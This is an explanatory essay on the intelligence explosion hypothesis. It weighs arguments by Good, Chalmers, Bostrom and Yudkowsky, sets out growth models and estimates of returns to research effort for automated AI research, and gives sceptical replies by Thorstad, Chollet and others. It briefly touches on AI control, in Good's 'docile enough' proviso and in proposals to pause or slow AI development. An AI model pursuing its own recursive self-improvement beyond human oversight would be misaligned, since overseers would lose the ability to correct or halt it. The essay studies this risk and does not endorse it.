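# Should a Rapid Intelligence Explosion Be Taken Seriously? The Arguments, the Doubts and the Proposed Responses

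## What is a rapid intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists. It is now a practical concern for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they hand a growing share of their research to those models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warned in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

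Many well-informed people cannot refute the argument that such an acceleration could happen. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Yet the practical response has been far smaller than the argument seems to call for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) states: "Relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared." Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Meanwhile, AI companies have carried on with their business, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its warning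 while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

Whether this gap between argument and action is reasonable depends partly on what the argument claims and partly on what taking it seriously would mean. People use both "rapid intelligence explosion" and "take seriously" in several senses.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

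In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that Good assumed, without saying so, that the process repeats. The first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research in particular. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose a machine with an ability of 1 builds a successor with an ability of 1.5, which builds one with an ability of 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none reaches 2. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because his premises make a better second machine plausible but leave open how much better it would be and how long it would take to build.

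In another respect, the modern argument requires less than Good's. To start the loop, an AI system has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to outdo people at everything. AI research here means all the work of developing AI systems, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to try. Much current discussion therefore focuses on the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task that the staff of leading developers now do.

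### Recursive self-improvement and its two routes

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this mechanism from an intelligence explosion, which is the process it might drive, and from a "singularity", which is the hypothetical end state.

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term to any loop in which AI helps improve AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". So two people can agree on the facts about AI companies in 2026 and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

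A rapid intelligence explosion could take the form of a single program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a broader arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. In this arrangement, the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. Progress at tasks alone does not meet that condition. Liu, Feng and colleagues' (2026) survey of the technical work, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separates the thing that changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. A translation system that gets better every month under a fixed training procedure is progressing at its task without any change to its improver.

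AI can speed up its own development by two routes. The software route is to improve algorithms, data, code and research methods. The hardware route is to make more and better computer chips. This increases compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. Better software can partly substitute for more hardware. If a new algorithm lets a company run the same AI system with a third of the processing, the company can do as much AI work as if it had three times as many chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product of these three rates, rounded down, is about tenfold annual growth in what the paper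 calls effective compute.

The routes differ most in how quickly one round of improvement can feed into the next. A company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and methods alone, while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant. They add that AI-driven gains in hardware would make an explosion more likely.

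### Kinds of growth

The debate depends on distinguishing exponential growth from other kinds of fast growth, though people often call them all "exponential". Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it grows by the same percentage every year, so the time it takes to double stays fixed. Some quantities grow faster than any exponential, and their doubling time shrinks as they grow. The table shows four quantities that all start at 2.

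| Year | Linear: add 2 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: square each year | Hyperbolic: first doubling takes two years, each later one half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | no finite value |

The last column follows a 1985 example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers, and that their work doubles the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for this endless series of doublings is four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity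 to become infinite, and reads the singularity as a sign that some process missing from the model must take over before then.

The hyperbolic column is also lower than the exponential one for the first three years, so an observer who compared only the totals in year 2 would have picked the wrong one as explosive. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI progress, where accelerating and decelerating forces operate together and their balance is hard to measure at the onset.

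The squaring column shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. Ord argues that this case deserves more attention than it gets, because each round of the loop takes some time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum time, growth may be extremely fast but cannot reach a singularity.

Ordinary exponential growth can be slow by these standards. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

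Rapid growth also tends to end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection in which population instead follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord agrees that AI progress would flatten eventually, but replies that a hyperbolic model can be right about a short period in which capabilities rise by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). So Thorstad and Ord disagree mainly about how far growth could go before it slows.

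### Three definitions that people mix up

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Under this definition, people may still be involved, and AI does not have to reach any particular level of capability.

Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. The definition describes the result as exponential growth in capabilities. Running without human intervention is a harder condition to meet than exponential growth, since the main inputs to AI have already grown exponentially for a decade with people in charge.

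Thorstad defines an intelligence explosion by how intelligent the machines become. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and that this will mark a fundamental break in history. Some defenders of the hypothesis do have increases that large in mind. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

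The same events can count as an intelligence explosion under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose that AI systems at one company do all the coding and run all the experiments while people choose the research directions, and that the company makes three years' worth of progress in six months. Chan and colleagues would count this as an intelligence explosion. It does not meet the definition in the interview study, because the process still needs people, and the gain is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. Now suppose that AI systems take over the whole process, but capability keeps doubling every two years, as before. This growth is self-sustaining and exponential, but it does not compress years of progress into a shorter time.

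Which objections count therefore depends on the definition. Thorstad argues that growth could not keep accelerating over so many orders of magnitude. Even if he is right, a burst of acceleration could still bring several years of AI progress within one year before it faded. Conversely, evidence that AI speeds up research inside companies supports the claim about pace, but it is much weaker support for the claim about machines a thousand times as intelligent as people. It is also unclear what "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean. Ord observes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that recent models often track the efficiency of AI systems instead.

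The definition by pace is the most useful for policy, because pace determines how long governments, companies and safety researchers have to react. It also fits the word "rapid" reasonably well, though some writers use such terms more strictly. Bostrom, for example, called a takeoff "fast" only if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it lasts months or years.

A rapid intelligence explosion is distinct from both superintelligence and a general acceleration of technology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AI might reach such a level through decades of steady progress without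 an explosion, and an explosion might end before reaching it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a general acceleration of technology, with a century of progress in a few years. That requires more than fast AI research, since new medicines and machines also need physical experiments, materials and factories. Chan and colleagues accept that, for such reasons, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

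### Three meanings of "taking it seriously"

Taking an intelligence explosion seriously can mean assigning it a substantial probability, say one in five within a decade. It can also mean thinking that it deserves attention, such as research, measurement, or a place in government planning. In the most demanding sense, it means accepting real sacrifices because of it, such as delayed products, expensive safeguards, or rules that may turn out to have been unnecessary. A person can consistently do one of these without the others.

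Thorstad examines the hypothesis carefully and at length, even though he thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial". Genewein and colleagues are much more open to the possibility. They want researchers to study what might slow the loop down and to track how far AI has automated AI research, which they call "a relatively modest measure". Even someone who put the chance of an explosion at 3% could easily support this proposal.

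A person can just as consistently expect an intelligence explosion without supporting burdensome precautions. Few people have been more confident of one than Good, yet while others with that belief call for delay, Good called for haste, writing that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good also wrote, in a passage quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, that such a machine is the last invention people need make "provided that the machine is docile enough". Nearly all the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed accepted that recursive improvement was possible, but they disagreed about red lines, limits whose crossing would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. These positions need not conflict, because what a person should do depends on which measures would work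 as well as on how likely the danger is, and people can accept that something is possible without expecting it.

The most familiar of these positions is to accept the expense of guarding against an event without thinking it likely. Households insure against fires they do not expect to have. Similarly, a legislator who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely can vote to make AI companies report how much of their research they have automated, and accept the expense to the companies as a kind of insurance premium.

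Proposals to slow AI development differ greatly in how much people would have to give up, and reports often blur these differences. Fortune described Anthropic's post of June 2026 as urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. But in the sentence Scientific American quoted from the post, Anthropic favours having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, which is less than a call to stop now. Creating that option would take agreements between rival developers and ways to check that each is keeping to them. Using it would mean giving up months or years of progress, along with any medicines and profits that progress would have brought, so a person can favour creating the option and be undecided about using it.

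A government or an AI company can't easily justify ignoring an intelligence explosion if it thinks there is a substantial chance of one. Private citizens can leave the subject to specialists. But an institution that has the power to act, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within a decade, has a strong reason to pay for better information. Measurement costs little compared with a needless pause or an explosion that nobody prepared for.

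## Why might AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

Philosophers have tried to fill the gaps in Good's argument with explicit premises, and economists have tried to fill them with equations whose quantities researchers can partly measure. The strongest current version of the argument requires that very large numbers of AI systems can do the ordinary work of AI researchers, and that this workforce grows faster than new discoveries become harder to make.

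### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided Good's argument into three claims. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, and the third is that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. All three claims assume there are no "defeaters", which are events or choices that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on AI research.

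Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Neither reason implies a date, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Chan and colleagues now judge that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

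Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how developers build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is copying a brain, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Companies build today's leading models with machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

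The argument depends most on the step to superintelligence. Suppose people build an AI system 10% more intelligent than themselves, which designs one that is 10% more intelligent still, and so on. After a hundred generations, intelligence would have grown almost 14,000-fold. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain were only half the last, progress would stall, as in the series of machines whose ability never reaches 2.

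Chalmers called this thesis the argument's "most crucial assumption", but argued that it only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. The evidence for it is slight, however. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Chalmers says that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that one case from the early days of computing can't show that the pattern would last over many generations.

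Chalmers also restated the argument without relying on general intelligence. It works for any ability whose increases bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming is an obvious candidate, since a better programmer may be able to write a better programming system. The explosion would then spread to other abilities only to the extent that they increase along with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

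### Effort divided by difficulty

Chalmers said little about speed beyond "within decades". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated speed as a separate question. In Bostrom's formula, as Thorstad sets it out, the rate at which intelligence improves equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of the problem, or how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. If effort doubles, progress becomes a third faster when difficulty rises by half, but a third slower when difficulty triples.

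Once AI systems supply most of the design effort, every gain in their intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Bostrom also gave reasons to think that further gains might stay fairly easy for a while. For example, developers could quickly improve a system that had learned from a small database by training it on the entire Library of Congress.

Bostrom's hyperbolic example, in which intelligence goes to infinity at 18 months, keeps difficulty constant. With constant difficulty, effort that rose only in proportion to intelligence would produce exponential growth, so the curve can go to infinity in a finite time only if effort rises faster than intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, quotes his warning that the equations are "intended for illustration only". Bostrom added that difficulty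 would stop being constant as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. The example illustrates that feedback speeds up progress more when AI systems do most of the work, but the 18-month figure is not based on any measurement.

A year earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had framed the issue as one of returns on investment, asking how much thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that physicists assembled in Chicago in 1942. The reaction could sustain itself only if k, the average number of further neutrons that resulted from each neutron, was at least 1. Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down.

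The pile shows how a small change in one number can separate a process that dies away from one that feeds itself, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate the threshold in advance, and nobody understands the design of minds that well. The growth model that researchers now use contains a similar number with an even sharper effect. If k stays above 1, the chain reaction grows exponentially, whereas a value above 1 in the AI model gives growth faster than any exponential.

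### The growth equation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduce the model by imagining a computer that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software has become twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers.

The pace from here depends on how much harder the next doubling is. If it takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. Discoveries become harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the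 one before.

Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that Ord traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, which covers both how efficiently it runs and what it can do. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for speed and skill.
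- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as software improves. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If it is above 0, that percentage falls.

While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire, and better software does not increase that number. Once AI does all the research, a new algorithm that halves the compute an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the algorithm makes training more efficient instead, the company can train more capable AI researchers with the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that this would also raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, though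 they call the assumption "potentially questionable". E then equals A multiplied by a constant in both cases.

Each doubling of software quality now has two opposite effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier discoveries, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. The growth rate rises when r is above 1, falls when r is below 1, and stays constant when r is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential.

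Eth and Davidson describe r more concretely as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In their example with papers, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion. They also show that progress can be fast even in a fizzle. If software doubled in the first month after full automation and r was 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

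### Ten times faster in 17 months

To estimate how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software improvements alone. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

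| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Software quality compared with the start | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | about 17 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the pace, a year of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

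The 4.5-month figure, λ and β are estimated from historical data, though the value of r they imply is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues assume that the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, that λ and β stay constant, and that shortages of compute or data do not slow progress. They also apply the equation to growth far faster than the few per cent a year at which economists have checked it.

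The value of λ, 1.40, is surprising because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made the others more productive. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.6, and β were lower so that r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 37 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but knowing r is not enough to predict how soon the acceleration would become dramatic.

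If the doublings in this example kept shortening at the same rate, as the equation predicts, infinitely many would be complete by month 19. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast. But their tenfold figure depends on the equation staying accurate until about two months before then.

Ord counters that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes growth in the quantity of AI labour but not in intelligence. Developers could also use that labour to make AI systems more intelligent, and presumably would where it helped most. On this view, the model gives something like a lower bound if its other assumptions hold.

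### The jump in the workforce

The 17-month example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden gain when AI systems take over the research. That gain could be large, because a company that can train an advanced model can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the text that one company's computers can generate in a day by the text that a day of research requires.

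By one estimate, OpenAI alone has the capacity to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, while the leading companies currently employ thousands. The estimate puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a piece of text roughly the size of a short word. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error either way in the tokens needed per day, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

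The calculation takes the number of tokens per run from an experiment and OpenAI's capacity from a rough outside estimate. Its crucial assumption is that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. But Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems to match experts might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would devote all of its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers.

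Even if the number is right, 20 million AI researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast, because they would duplicate work and compete for the chips that experiments need. But Chan and colleagues argue that if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in their number or speed should matter as well. They also estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

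### Putting probabilities on the result

Eth and Davidson focused on whether r would be above 1. Their best guess was that r would be between about 0.5 and 2 if the stock of hardware stayed constant, and they concluded that accelerating progress was "at least decently likely". Davidson and Houlden extended this work in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They added the jump at the start and a limit on how good software can become, to estimate how fast progress would get and how far it would go.

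Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. Using a simple economic formula and their median assumptions, they estimate that software progress would become about 15 times as fast. The speed-up is much smaller than the increase in labour because of duplicated work and because their model gives compute for experiments as much weight as labour.

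They then ran the model many times, each time drawing four quantities at random from the ranges in the table. Their version of r accounts for the compute that experiments need.

| Quantity | Range | Median | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' opinions and simple models, lowered for caution |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | A measurement for image recognition, adjusted by judgement |
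| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumption about duplicated work and the importance of labour |

Only r starts from a direct measurement of research and its results, and even its final value depends a good deal on judgement. The measured value for image recognition was about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raised it to 4 to include greater capability and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to 1.2 because hardware would no longer be growing and they expect returns to worsen over time. The evidence for the initial speed-up includes a survey of just five researchers, who thought automation of this kind would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times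 as fast.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative quantity. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first system to automate AI research will take about 10^28 computing operations to train. They estimate that a human uses roughly 10^24 to learn over a lifetime, so training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then add another four to ten orders of magnitude because AI could learn better than people do, for example from better data. Efficiency gains of that size would far exceed any on record.

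From these inputs, the model gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 40% that it would happen within four months. For more than ten years of progress, the probabilities are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. A "year" of progress means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to additional compute. Because the model holds compute constant, three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, they note that about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

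The feedback loop contributes less to this result than the name "intelligence explosion" suggests. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits, so an r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to average six times its recent pace of improvement, and an eightfold jump at the start could achieve that with very little acceleration afterwards. A sceptic who rejects Chalmers's proportionality thesis would therefore still need a reason to doubt the jump.

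Changing the method barely affects the three-year figure. When the model allows for the time companies need to train each new system from scratch, the probability stays at 57%. When the model has AI speeding up research gradually in the years before full automation, it is 59%, though the probability of ten years of progress in one rises from 18% to 32%. These variations can't correct for errors in the inputs, and Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" whose specific numbers deserve little faith. They are more confident that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

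All these probabilities apply only if AI systems have already taken over AI research and nobody slows the work down to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risks. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought full automation within a decade was 50% likely would put the chance of three years' progress in one year at about 30%.

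## Would further improvements become too hard to find?

A sudden increase in the research workforce could speed up AI progress, but the speed-up would last only if the new researchers kept finding improvements. Each discovery might take far more work than the last. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns and have found it in many fields.

### Chips, drugs and crops

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, was falling sharply. Their leading example is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The industry roughly kept to that schedule from 1971 to 2014, but by the end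 it needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do so, which means that research productivity had fallen by the same factor.

Thorstad cites similar declines in other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields slowed by 15%.

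Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything, while the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Replacing human researchers with AI would help in one respect, because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute to a field, and AI systems are much better at holding large amounts of knowledge. But the easy ideas have already been found, so AI researchers would also have to look for the harder ones.

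All this shows that research gets harder, but whether an automated research loop would fizzle depends on how much harder each step is than the last. By that measure, the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. In the growth model, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If chips had designed chips, and twice the density had meant twice as many designers, the record would correspond to an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

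That figure is too high to use for AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's group measured all research spending, including equipment, whereas a software-driven explosion has to run on extra labour alone, which lowers r. In other fields, r also looks lower than it does for chips. Spending on crop research rose by about 2.4% a year, so r there was above 1 only if yields rose faster than that, and their growth was slowing. Still, the chip example shows that even a steep fall in research productivity can't settle the matter by itself, because it has to be weighed against the growth of the workforce.

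### Does self-improvement follow a straight line?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a broader version of the objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that the world is full of self-improving processes. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, bigger empires can raise bigger armies, and investors with more money can make more money. None of these has exploded. In his view, they advance along a straight line or an S-curve because another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or because their growth provokes resistance.

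Chollet argued that science is the closest parallel to self-improving AI, and that its progress is linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers have to train for longer and work in narrower fields. He also argued that the ability to design AI lies mostly in civilisation's shared tools, such as books, computers and mathematics, so better "brains" would not speed up progress much.

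Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. The world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, which means people have found ways around every input that threatened to run short.

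Yudkowsky also objected to treating all feedback loops alike. The neutrons in a nuclear weapon form a feedback loop, and so does an investor's savings account, but the first is far faster. Against the claim that brains are not the bottleneck, he imagined AI researchers whose minds ran a thousand times faster while their access to computers stayed limited. Experiments would hold them back, so progress might speed up only fifty-fold, but it would hardly stay at the same pace. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself.

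Yudkowsky is right about GDP, and Chollet's general claim fails. But growth of a few per cent a year is sustained growth, not an explosion, and part of it came from population growth. The fifty-fold figure is a guess. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, while an AI research idea may take weeks to test.

The two men disagreed less about science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that its recent progress had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy and allowed that discoveries in physics might be running out. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but argued that scientific progress had been accelerating because science produces its own tools. For instance, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations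 help physicists. It's hard to say who was right, since there is no agreed unit for measuring progress in physics.

Even if science did advance in a straight line, automated AI research would have a feedback loop that human science mostly lacks. An advance in AI software would let a company run more or better AI researchers the same week, whereas a discovery in physics produces more physicists only slowly and indirectly. Steady progress from a growing number of human scientists suggests diminishing returns, which the growth model already includes. For fully automated research to advance in a straight line, β, the measure of how fast discoveries get harder, would have to exceed λ, the measure of how much extra researchers add, by 1. In the estimates Chan and colleagues used, β is 0.39 lower than λ.

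More recent sceptics tend to expect inefficiencies within the self-improvement loop instead. *Lossy self-improvement*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts a trend "more linear than exponential" even as AI models become central to their own development. Lambert argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition, which amounts to a low λ in the growth model. Even with a more linear trend, he expects sustained AI improvements to destabilise society within a few years.

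### How far could the acceleration go?

Thorstad's objections are more about whether rapid growth in intelligence could last than whether it could start. The forecast of infinite population in 2026 was wrong because the modellers extended a real trend beyond the conditions that had produced it, and Thorstad thinks believers in an intelligence explosion risk the same mistake. They have to show that growth would stay fast while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even a mild tendency for research to get harder would become severe when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

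But the workforce compounds too. In the chip example, a 15% increase per doubling compounds to an eighteen-fold increase over 21 doublings, but a workforce that doubled each time would have grown two-million-fold. Compounding therefore supports the sceptic's case only if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits, but they say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Thorstad gives transistor size as an example of such a limit, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Software has no equally obvious limit. Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Several years of AI progress in one year might go no further than that.

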